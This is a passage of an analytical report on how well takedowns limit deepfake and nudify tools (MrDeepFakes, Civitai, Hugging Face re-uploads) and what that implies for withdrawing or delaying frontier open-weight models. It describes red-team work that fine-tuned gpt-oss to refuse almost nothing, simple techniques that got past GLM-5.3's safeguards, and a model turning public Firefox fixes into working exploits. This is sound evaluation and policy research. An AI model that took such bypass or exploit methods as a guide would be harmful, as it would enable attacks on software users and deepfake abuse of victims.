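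VICE found that some members were already setting up their own Discord channels and websites in preparation for a ban, and that the tools for making the videos were still easy to find. Reddit also left up three offshoot forums that did not allow pornography.

MrDeepFakes opened just over a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum, according to NYU Tandon's *Studying the online deepfake community*, which summarizes research on both communities. Members of both mostly discussed technique, and many said they were committed to lawful and ethical use, but most of the videos they made or requested were non-consensual pornography. The new site therefore replaced both the videos and the technical help that Reddit's forum had offered.

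According to a study quoted in NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), by November 2023 MrDeepFakes had 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, with more than 1.5 billion views.

The timing suggests that Reddit's ban helped to create MrDeepFakes, but it doesn't show that the ban was useless. The forum was growing quickly on a very popular website, and if Reddit had left it alone, it might have reached more people than MrDeepFakes did. The ban also kept the videos away from people who would have come across them while using Reddit for other things. But the operators of a dedicated site had no reason to ban its users, and MrDeepFakes lasted seven years. To compare the two outcomes, researchers would need counts of videos and viewers across all these platforms from early 2018 onwards.

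### How synthetic control works

MrDeepFakes closed on 5 May 2025. According to a notice on its homepage, it closed because a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and data had been lost. The House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act one week earlier.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used synthetic control to estimate how these events affected three other forums, comparing each forum's deepfake section with a combination of its ordinary pornography sections.

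Suppose a deepfake section had 100, 110 and 120 posts in the three weeks before the closure. In those weeks, one ordinary section had 80, 100 and 120 posts, and another had 120 every week. The average of the two ordinary sections matches the deepfake section's figure in each week. In the week after the closure, the ordinary sections had 140 and 120 posts, so their average predicts 130 for the deepfake section. If it had 160, the estimated effect of the closure is 30 extra posts.

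A computer does the same with dozens of sections and about 25 weeks of earlier data to find the shares that reproduce the deepfake section most closely. No share can be negative, and they must add up to one. The method can't be used if no blend fits well, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro discarded two of their comparisons for that reason.

A gap might still be due to chance. To check, the researchers pretended that each ordinary section in turn was the one affected and built a blend of the others for it. For every section they then calculated

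*R* = average squared gap after the events ÷ average squared gap before them

A high *R* means that a section followed its blend closely at first and then moved away from it. If the deepfake section has the highest *R* of *N* sections, the p-value (the chance of it ranking that high if the events had made no difference) is 1/*N*. With only ten sections to compare, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the effect.

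The method also assumes that if MrDeepFakes had stayed open, the deepfake section would have kept its old relationship to the ordinary sections. That is a strong assumption for 2025, because AI tools were improving quickly and AI-made pornography could have grown faster than other pornography anyway.

### What happened on three other forums

The researchers do not name the two pornography forums, which are called A and B here. The third is a large anonymous message board with a section where people ask others to find or make sexual images. The table shows average weekly gaps over the 23 weeks after the House vote. A contributor counts as newly active when they post after at least two months without posting.

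| Section | Measure | Weekly gap | Rank of *R* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Forum B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Forum B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
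| Forum B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| Message board, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

There is no evidence here that the vote and the closure reduced deepfakes on the remaining forums. It is less clear whether they caused the increases, because each forum's increase has another plausible explanation.

Forum A is the most natural successor to MrDeepFakes, since its deepfake section allows only deepfakes of well-known adults. But posting there began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, so the closure in May can't have started the increase. The researchers repeated the analysis starting from 16 March, a British deadline for websites to assess their risk of illegal content. The weekly gap hardly changed, at 763 posts, but *R* rose from 79 to 635 because the blend now fitted the earlier weeks much better. Users may have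 been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one, or something else may have brought them in.

On forum B, the growth was in a section for anything made with AI, which can include images of invented people. The fakes section, which is for images altered to look like someone else, showed no significant change. Posts about celebrities drifted downwards. Posters choose their own labels on this forum, so some may have stopped using the riskier ones.

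The message board was offline from 14 to 25 April because of an outage, and it returned three days before the House vote. Activity in its request section was below the estimate before the outage and soon rose above it afterwards. The researchers read the text of 1,000 opening posts from across the study period and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, and posters often described them as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates. On MrDeepFakes, by contrast, 95.3% of the people targeted were celebrity women, according to the study that NPR quotes. It is therefore not obvious that people who lost access to the celebrity videos on MrDeepFakes would move to this board.

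Civitai's ban on models of real people also fell within the 23 weeks. It may have led people who had relied on those models to ask strangers for fakes instead.

The study also doesn't test the TAKE IT DOWN Act in operation. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three forums was removing deepfakes. Forum A appears to ignore removal requests, while posts on the message board usually disappear within days, before anyone could process a request. The study measured how people responded to the prospect of a law, and people might respond differently to prosecutions.

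### How a rise elsewhere can hide a fall

Even if the closure did cause these increases, total activity could still have fallen. Suppose that without a closure, one site would carry 1,000 new fakes a week and the others 500 in total. If the first site closes and the others rise to 900, a study of only the surviving sites would show an 80% increase, but the total would have fallen by 40%, from 1,500 to 900. The total falls whenever the other sites gain less than the closed site would have carried.

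Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had no weekly figures for MrDeepFakes, but they cite an earlier count of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over the site's recorded life. Forum A's 737 extra posts a week add up to about 17,000 in 23 weeks, roughly a third of that lifetime total. Its 111 extra newly active contributors a week add up to about 2,600, more than the 1,880 counted on MrDeepFakes.

If the counts are comparable, the total number of posts probably rose. But there weren't enough former MrDeepFakes contributors to produce this increase by moving. Some of its viewers may have begun to post, or many of the new contributors may have had nothing to do with the site. (The comparison is rough. A post can be a long video or a few pictures, and a person who takes two long breaks can count as newly active twice.)

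Fewer people may now see sexual deepfakes, even though more people are posting them, if most of MrDeepFakes' viewers never looked for a replacement. The site's 1.5 billion views averaged about 22 million a month from its opening to November 2023. The study did not measure views on the other forums.

### Civitai's rule changes

Closing a forum removes finished images and a meeting place, while a model host can remove the tools used to make the images. Civitai was the most important host for tools that depict real people, and it tightened its rules on them in three steps.

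| Date | New rule | Effect on models of real people |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No paid requests for depictions of real people | Still allowed |
| April 2025 | No incest, self-harm or certain fetishes | Still allowed, but harder to find and no longer a source of income |
| May 2025 | No models made to depict real people | Banned |

Enforcement of the first rule has been incomplete. Civitai lets users offer its virtual currency as a "bounty" for a model or picture they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. They found 323 that asked for depictions of real people, 289 of them women. Of the 323, 24 showed or asked for explicit content. Such requests continued after August 2024. The total covers months before and after the rule, so it doesn't show whether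 the rule made them rarer.

Civitai also had a warning for bounties involving real people, which limited them to non-sexual images and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones. Civitai may be able to improve enforcement by focusing on the most active users, since the most active fifth of those who requested deepfakes posted 56% of the requests.

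Payment companies prompted Civitai to tighten its rules in 2025. On 23 April it banned several kinds of sexual and violent content, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. In May it banned all models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributed this ban to payment processors and new laws, and predicted that it would seriously hamper the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a while. Wagner and Cetinic note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as compliance with regulations, not as a response to the harm.

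In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all of the roughly 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000. But the ban could do little for people whose abusers make their own models, because an abuser can train an adapter on a classmate's photographs without uploading it to a host.

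### Did the models migrate?

Wang and colleagues followed models across eight hosts, one of which is an archive that lists models from other hosts and links to copies of their files. Three of their figures need careful interpretation, though they seem to show that takedowns fail.

Of the 23,947 models in the study, 9,760 (40.76%) were copies that a host had taken from another host. This count includes all 8,318 entries on the archive, because the archive copies models from other hosts. It also treats different versions and copies of a model as separate models. The percentage measures how widely hosts duplicate one another's collections, whether or not anyone has banned the original.

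The second figure is that 997 of the archive's 8,318 entries (11.99%), all originally from Civitai, were models that stayed reachable after a ban. They make up about 4% of all the models in the study. The share of banned models that stayed reachable would be more useful, but calculating it would require a list of everything the hosts removed, including models that nobody saved.

We can't tell from the 997 how many tools for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) survived a ban, since only 935 models in the study were for depicting real people.

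Third, more of the study's models appeared in April 2025 than in any other month. The archive had 61.87% of that month's models, and 78.91% of the archive's models from that month arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced its stricter content rules. Civitai gained 451 models that month, so the archive must have added at least about 570 on that one day.

This looks more like a bulk import than the mass migration Wang and colleagues describe. If developers had moved, their uploads to Civitai should have fallen, but they barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. A few people with automatic tools can copy hundreds of models in a day, whereas hundreds of developers would probably take longer to react. The researchers traced 3,820 of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where just 424 accounts had uploaded them. Two collections there held the same 9,982 files.

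The announcement on 23 April may well have prompted someone to start copying the models. But the models stayed on Civitai unless they broke its rules, and copying them did not by itself mean that anyone had switched to the archive.

The steady uploads to Civitai are also weak evidence about the effect of the ban on depicting real people, because that ban came only in May and affected a small part of what Wang and colleagues counted. The April rules did not forbid most pornography, so most developers had no reason to leave.

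### Copies on Hugging Face

Evidence of copying after the May ban is more direct. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 of the models that Civitai had deleted. Volunteers organised the re-uploading on Discord and shared a program for uploading models in batches. The short time Civitai gave the original uploaders before removing their models also gave the volunteers time to save copies.

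404 Media found copies of about a tenth of the 50,000 or more deleted models. Hugging Face may have hosted more, and copies may also exist elsewhere. If the volunteers saved the most popular models first, a tenth of the models could account for much more than a tenth of the use.

The move to Hugging Face made the models harder to find. The copies had uninformative names, so searching there for a celebrity would not turn them up. People found them through a separate website that matched old Civitai listings to the new files. Committed users lost little as long as that website stayed up, but people who used to search Civitai by name lost the obvious route and might not have known about the website.

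Hugging Face could have found the copies much as 404 Media did. Wagner and Cetinic had given 404 Media's reporter a list of the deleted models with each file's hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Exact copies have the same hash even if they are renamed, so a host could check every upload against such a list. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share these hashes and tell one another what they have removed. Comparing hashes would not catch altered files, but it would make bulk copying much less convenient. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, but more appeared within a week. Its task was harder because programmers were rewriting the code.

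More than a week after 404 Media's report, Hugging Face was still hosting the models, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. On 24 July, after Transformer had sent it a list of links, the company removed only some of the models and left the most prolific uploaders' accounts open.

Kamachee and colleagues write that some copies remained available for nearly five months despite multiple requests. Transformer's article gives a similar figure for a single model, which had been on Hugging Face for almost five months by late July. That model must have been uploaded before Civitai's ban, so the figure doesn't measure how long the re-uploaded copies lasted.

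A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that Hugging Face had removed some of the tools identified in the first investigation but still hosted many others. One user offered more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. Most of the accounts identified in 2025 still seemed to exist, though some or all of their content was gone.

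The two companies' different rules help to explain the result. In 2025 Civitai banned any model made to depict a real person. Hugging Face forbade sexual content made without explicit consent, but did not explicitly ban models of real people. It therefore had to judge what each file was for, and uploaders had removed most of the clues.

### Evidence that closures can work

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also review research on other kinds of takedown, which has found mixed results. Some studies, including one of hate speech after a round of Reddit bans in 2015, found that bans reduced activity and abusive language on the platform that imposed them. Others found that communities moved to less visible places and stayed active there.

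Reducing abuse on the original platform helps the people it targets if they use that platform. Hate speech that moves off Reddit, for example, no longer reaches Reddit's other users. But a fake nude on an obscure forum can still harm the person in it, especially if someone she knows finds it, though a smaller audience makes that less likely.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe a case where researchers did study the audience. In 2018, two large websites for sex advertisements stopped operating two weeks after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, offshore websites had significantly more advertisements and more visitors, and the study found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. This is stronger evidence of displacement than a count of posts. But advertisers needed a new site to keep earning money, while someone who looked at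 deepfakes out of curiosity could easily stop.

Some preliminary evidence suggests that laws deter people from making or posting deepfakes. For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz searched about two dozen deepfake websites for the names of roughly 2,200 members of parliament in eight democracies. Women were far more likely than men to appear. Members were less likely to appear if their country had an explicit law against deepfake abuse.

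The second result covers only eight countries, so it could easily reflect something else. For example, politicians in some countries are better known abroad, and the websites may cater mainly to speakers of certain languages. A stronger test would follow the same countries before and after they passed a law. Still, Shultz counts how often people became targets across many sites, which is a closer measure of total misuse than the number of posts on one forum.

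Payment companies have influenced hosts more visibly than legislators. Tensor.Art, another site for sharing image models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models after pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports. When several hosts adopt similar rules, uploaders have fewer convenient places to post models. But payment pressure has limits. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that sites which lose their card processors often turn to cryptocurrency or less scrupulous advertisers, and that many people who make fakes on request do it for free.

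### Nudify sites

Most people who want a fake nude can get one without going to a model host, by using a "nudify" website or app that runs the model for them. These services usually make money, and they depend on search engines, ad networks, app stores and payment companies, any of which can cut them off.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, examined 31 of these websites. Together they received 21 million visits a month, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. This figure is a useful baseline for judging later enforcement, but it can't show whether earlier enforcement worked. It is lower than Graphika's figure of 24 million visitors in September 2023, but that isn't evidence that traffic fell, because Graphika counted people rather than visits and covered a different group of sites.

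The researchers also found that Google, Yahoo and Bing all returned at least one such tool among the first 20 results for obvious search terms, and that a tool came first every time on Bing. Of 410,592 online mentions of the sites and tools between June 2020 and July 2025, more than 70% were on X, many of them apparently from automated accounts.

Advertisers find ways around the rules too. Shultz and the news outlet Indicator found that thousands of Facebook advertisements for nudify apps gave false or unverifiable names where European law requires the buyer's identity. In Singapore and Taiwan, similar advertisements gave genuine details. Shultz suggests that these countries' rules may be easier to enforce. Meta, Facebook's owner, may also have chosen not to check the European entries.

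The effect of a takedown is easier to measure for nudify sites than for forums, because analytics companies estimate visits to each nudify site. If Bing removed these sites from its results, researchers could compare total monthly visits before and after, counting the 31 sites and any new ones that appeared. A fall in the total would be evidence that some people had given up, especially if visits through other search engines did not fall at the same time.

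## Which precedents carry over to frontier model weights

People can copy a frontier model's weights much as they copied DeepNude and VibeVoice, so those failed withdrawals are a good guide to what would happen if a developer tried to withdraw weights after releasing them. The earlier cases are a worse guide to the harm that would follow, because most of the recorded abuse consists of many separate acts by people with little skill, while the worst misuse of a frontier model might be one attack by a skilled group. Delaying a release can still help where defenders have something to fix, but on most measures open-weight models now trail closed ones by only about three to seven months.

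| Feature | Media tools | Frontier models | Best earlier guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Files that spread within days | Much larger files on the same hosts | WizardLM-2 |
| Hardware | A home computer | Servers, for the largest models | DeepNude's successor on Telegram |
| Likely abusers | Very many, mostly unskilled | Many for fraud and hacking, few for biological weapons | Musser's propagandists |
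| Type of harm | Many separate acts | Many small harms, perhaps a few very large ones | None for the largest harms |
| Repair | Little that defenders can fix | Software flaws | Project Glasswing |
| Substitutes | About four months after DALL-E 2 | Three to seven months on most measures | Stable Diffusion |
| Safeguards after fine-tuning | Easy to undo | Refusals easy to undo, missing knowledge sometimes harder | *Deep Ignorance* |

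### Copies and computers

WizardLM-2 is the closest precedent for copying because it was also a large language model, and copies survived even though Microsoft deleted it within hours. The main reason to doubt the comparison is size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than most enthusiasts would store just in case. But hosting companies have the space and a commercial reason to keep a copy, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, and they could download the weights in a little more than three hours over a one-gigabit connection.

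Hardware is a bigger obstacle. A teenager could run Stable Diffusion on a gaming computer but would need someone else's servers to run Kimi K3. That prevents misuse only if nobody supplies the servers, and after DeepNude was withdrawn, one Telegram bot provided the computing for a community of about 100,000 people. Running a large open model is also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that a long attempt to break into a simulated network costs about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

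The Telegram bot could still mislead as a precedent, because its operator needed only modest equipment. Anyone offering Kimi K3 to thousands of people would need many specialised chips, usually rented from a company that knows who is paying. But this obstacle weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

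### Few attackers or many

For fraud and ordinary hacking, the propagandists in Musser's calculation, who switch to a published model when it is cheaper, are a better guide than teenagers making fake nudes. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at Dream have already found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The comparison is weaker for a criminal planning one enormous theft, who could afford a much better tool than a propagandist posting millions of cheap messages.

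No earlier case is a good guide to a catastrophe, and a small calculation shows why the evidence about casual users doesn't transfer. Suppose that 1,000 people would try to use a published model for a catastrophic attack, but only ten have the skill, and each of those has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If 1,000 hypothetical people attempt a misuse that requires skill, an obstacle that turns away the 900 who lack it cuts attempts by 90% but leaves the danger unchanged, because those 900 would have failed anyway. Awkward software tends to stop people like them. With fake nudes, most of the people it stops would have succeeded, so each one who gives up means less harm.

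The best reply is that a frontier model may reduce the skill an attack requires. If it can do the hardest parts itself, some of the 990 become dangerous, and obstacles that discourage casual users matter again.

Hacking is the first domain where people can observe this with an openly available model. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete attacks on software without human help. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) repeats his argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. He expected security incidents to become more frequent as existing problems accelerated, but he did not expect a new kind of disaster. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold and little seemed to have changed more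 than a month after its weights came out.

Then researchers and companies disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software in quick succession, which people began to call "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a long and expensive period of repair. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since the attacker must still, for example, get victims to visit a malicious page.

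Neither observation is conclusive. A quiet month is as weak a test as the ten weeks OpenAI spent watching for misuse of GPT-2. The disclosures are also hard to interpret, because they count flaws found, often by defenders, rather than successful attacks.

### What defenders can repair

Project Glasswing is the best guide to what defenders can do about hacking, because Mozilla's repairs to Firefox work against an attacker using any model. The best argument against relying on Glasswing comes from Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026). In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, they gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but had not yet delivered to users. The model used these to locate the flaws and build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

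GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. A beginner would have to spend more, since the researchers' Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, including a realistic test environment. Attacks on the latest versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Attempts on Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 and produced no working attack.

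Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week.

Vaccines and better detection reduce the damage from outbreaks, but they take much longer to develop and distribute than weekly software updates. Fake nudes may be a better precedent for biology, because nobody can make potential victims immune to those either. That comparison is probably too pessimistic in one respect, since governments would spend far more on preventing a pandemic than anyone has spent on preventing deepfakes.

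### How far behind open models are

Estimates of the replication lag differ because they measure different things. Raschka takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. AISI and Barry measure only hacking ability.

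| Measure | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days |
| General index, best American open model, same day | Raschka | 177 days |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of task, September 2026 | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
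| Hacking, mid-2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is a reason to be wary of the shortest figures. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is at new problems.

Raschka's figure also grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

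The lag between open and closed models has shortened in hacking. AISI found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. By mid-2026, GLM-5.2's performance on 70 short tasks matched that of closed models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled on them because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going.

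A developer that holds a model back may have more time than Raschka's method implies. He counts the American model Ergo's lag from 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) treats GLM-5.3 as the arrival of an open model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's, which puts the lag between those two models at roughly five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, and a model can have similar abilities without matching another's score, but their estimate falls within AISI's range.

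Stable Diffusion followed DALL-E 2 after about four months, which looks like a good guide to how soon a substitute appears. The best objection is that today's short lags depend on a few companies that can afford to train such models and choose to publish them. If those companies stopped publishing, the next open model might take much longer to appear, as Flux did after Stable Diffusion.

### How much time a delay protects

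AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If a developer delays its release by *d* months and an open substitute arrives after *s* months, the delay protects people for at most the smaller of the two:

protected time = min(*d*, *s*)

The value of that time depends on how fast defenders work. If they repair a fraction *m* of the remaining flaws each month, the share they finish before the protection ends is

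1 − (1 − *m*)^min(*d*, *s*)

By early November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, open-source projects had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, or roughly 2% a month. The true rate for each flaw is higher, since Anthropic reported many of them late in the period. The table compares the 2% rate with 30% a month, an invented figure for a company with plenty of staff. Each cell gives the protected time, then the share of repairs finished at the slow rate and at the fast rate.

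| Delay | Substitute after 3 months | Substitute after 5 months | Substitute after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months: 4%, 51% | 2 months: 4%, 51% | 2 months: 4%, 51% |
| 6 months | 3 months: 6%, 66% | 5 months: 10%, 83% | 6 months: 11%, 88% |
| 12 months | 3 months: 6%, 66% | 5 months: 10%, 83% | 7 months: 13%, 92% |

If a substitute arrives after five months, extending the delay from two months to a year raises the slow projects' share only from 4% to 10%. Giving those projects enough help to reach the fast rate would raise their share to 51% with the original two-month delay. Funding maintainers may therefore achieve more than extending the delay.

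*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) makes the stronger claim in its title. Given these figures, that claim goes too far for well-staffed defenders, who could finish most of their repairs even with a three-month lag, but it is closer to the truth for volunteers.

The calculation has several weaknesses:

- **Nobody knows *s* in advance.** If a substitute is equally likely after three or seven months, the average is five months, but a six-month delay gives an average of only 4.5 months' protection. It gives three months in one case and six in the other.
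- **The delay can change *s*.** Competitors may follow a cautious developer's example and publish later. They may also see a gap in the market and hurry.
- **A substitute may be worse or more expensive.** Some attackers would then wait for the better model, so a delay longer than *s* could still prevent some harm.
- **Repairs take time to reach users.** Ament and colleagues' experiment shows that attackers can exploit that interval, which the formula ignores.
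- **New models find new flaws.** Defenders never finish a fixed list, as the formula assumes.

For dangers that nobody can repair, *m* is close to zero and a delay only postpones the harm. Postponing it has some value, but waiting doesn't make publishing safer. Anyone who argues for waiting in biology therefore needs to explain what will improve in the meantime.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before publishing weights, a developer can test how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, "High" would mean giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The second was whether publishing that model would significantly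 advance what open models could do in biology.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker with technical experts, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker is near the top of Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Wallace and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and was about as capable as before. They trained it further in biology, using web search and expert material, and separately in hacking, using 264 security puzzles.

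The biology tests compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open model DeepSeek R1 with web search.

The extra training made little difference in hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Without hints, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete any of the simulated network attacks.

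OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, so Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small.

The test was cautious in one way, because OpenAI retrained only its own model. It therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But the test compared gpt-oss with other open models only in biology. In hacking, it compared gpt-oss only with o3, which OpenAI can still monitor or switch off. The security puzzles also didn't include any previously unknown flaws in real software.

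The result adds to the evidence on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, found that filtering had a lasting effect, and its strictest filter removed every flagged document. Its experiments are the better guide for a developer willing to filter that thoroughly. The best reason to distrust them is their small scale. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models they used, and a model that large might infer some of the missing knowledge from what it did learn.

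Wallace and colleagues share Bengio and colleagues' concern that a series of small advances could add up, in this case to High capability.

### What later developers did

It is unclear how many later developers ran a comparable test. Z.ai reportedly took steps of a different kind before releasing GLM-5.3. KrASIA reports that the company delayed the public release by about two weeks to run more security checks and strengthen safeguards. Axios adds that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments first. This was a staged release of an open-weight model, though much shorter than GPT-2's.

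In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others found similar weaknesses in the previous model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit.

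Governments have filled part of the gap by testing open models after release. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. Defenders can use such tests to learn what to prepare for, but the results come too late to influence the decision to publish. They may also understate the danger. AISI, for instance, made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

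### Rules in the United States and Europe

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It thought there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act.

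In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a framework for reviewing AI models that reportedly exempts American open-weight models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not published the framework by mid-October, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question. Washington debated a ban over the summer but decided against it, according to Mozilla's report.

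If American open models were exempt, the government would review hosted models, which their providers can correct or withdraw later, but not open models, which nobody can recall. The argument for the exemption is that American open models currently add little to what people can already download. The best of them is about three months behind the best Chinese one on Raschka's index, and an American review would not stop anyone from downloading the Chinese model. That argument would fail for an American model with an unusual strength in a field such as biology, and it would no longer hold if an American company took the lead.

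In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, whatever its country of origin. This requirement would work best on companies that want to sell to American customers, and least well on an anonymous user who downloads the files from abroad.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lets developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open licence skip some of the technical documentation that others must supply. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are open.

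Some of those duties suit hosted models better than open weights. A developer cannot report an incident on a stranger's computer that nobody has told it about, and it cannot repair the copy involved. For open weights, most of the Act's effect has to come from what developers do before publication.

### Control after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints where a government can still intervene. The June directive on Fable 5, which required a licence to give foreigners access, was effective because Anthropic could turn off its own servers. The same rule would amount to a ban on publishing open weights, because anyone in the world can download them.

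Such a rule would face legal and practical objections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on, and whether a government could implement one. Civitai's experience gives some reason to doubt that it could. Within weeks, volunteers copied thousands of the site's banned models to another host, without needing one in another country.

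Model hosts could still be one place to restrict access to weights, especially if they share lists of banned files. The record suggests that removals would hinder casual users most, so they are better suited to limiting fraud and harassment than to stopping a planned attack by experts.

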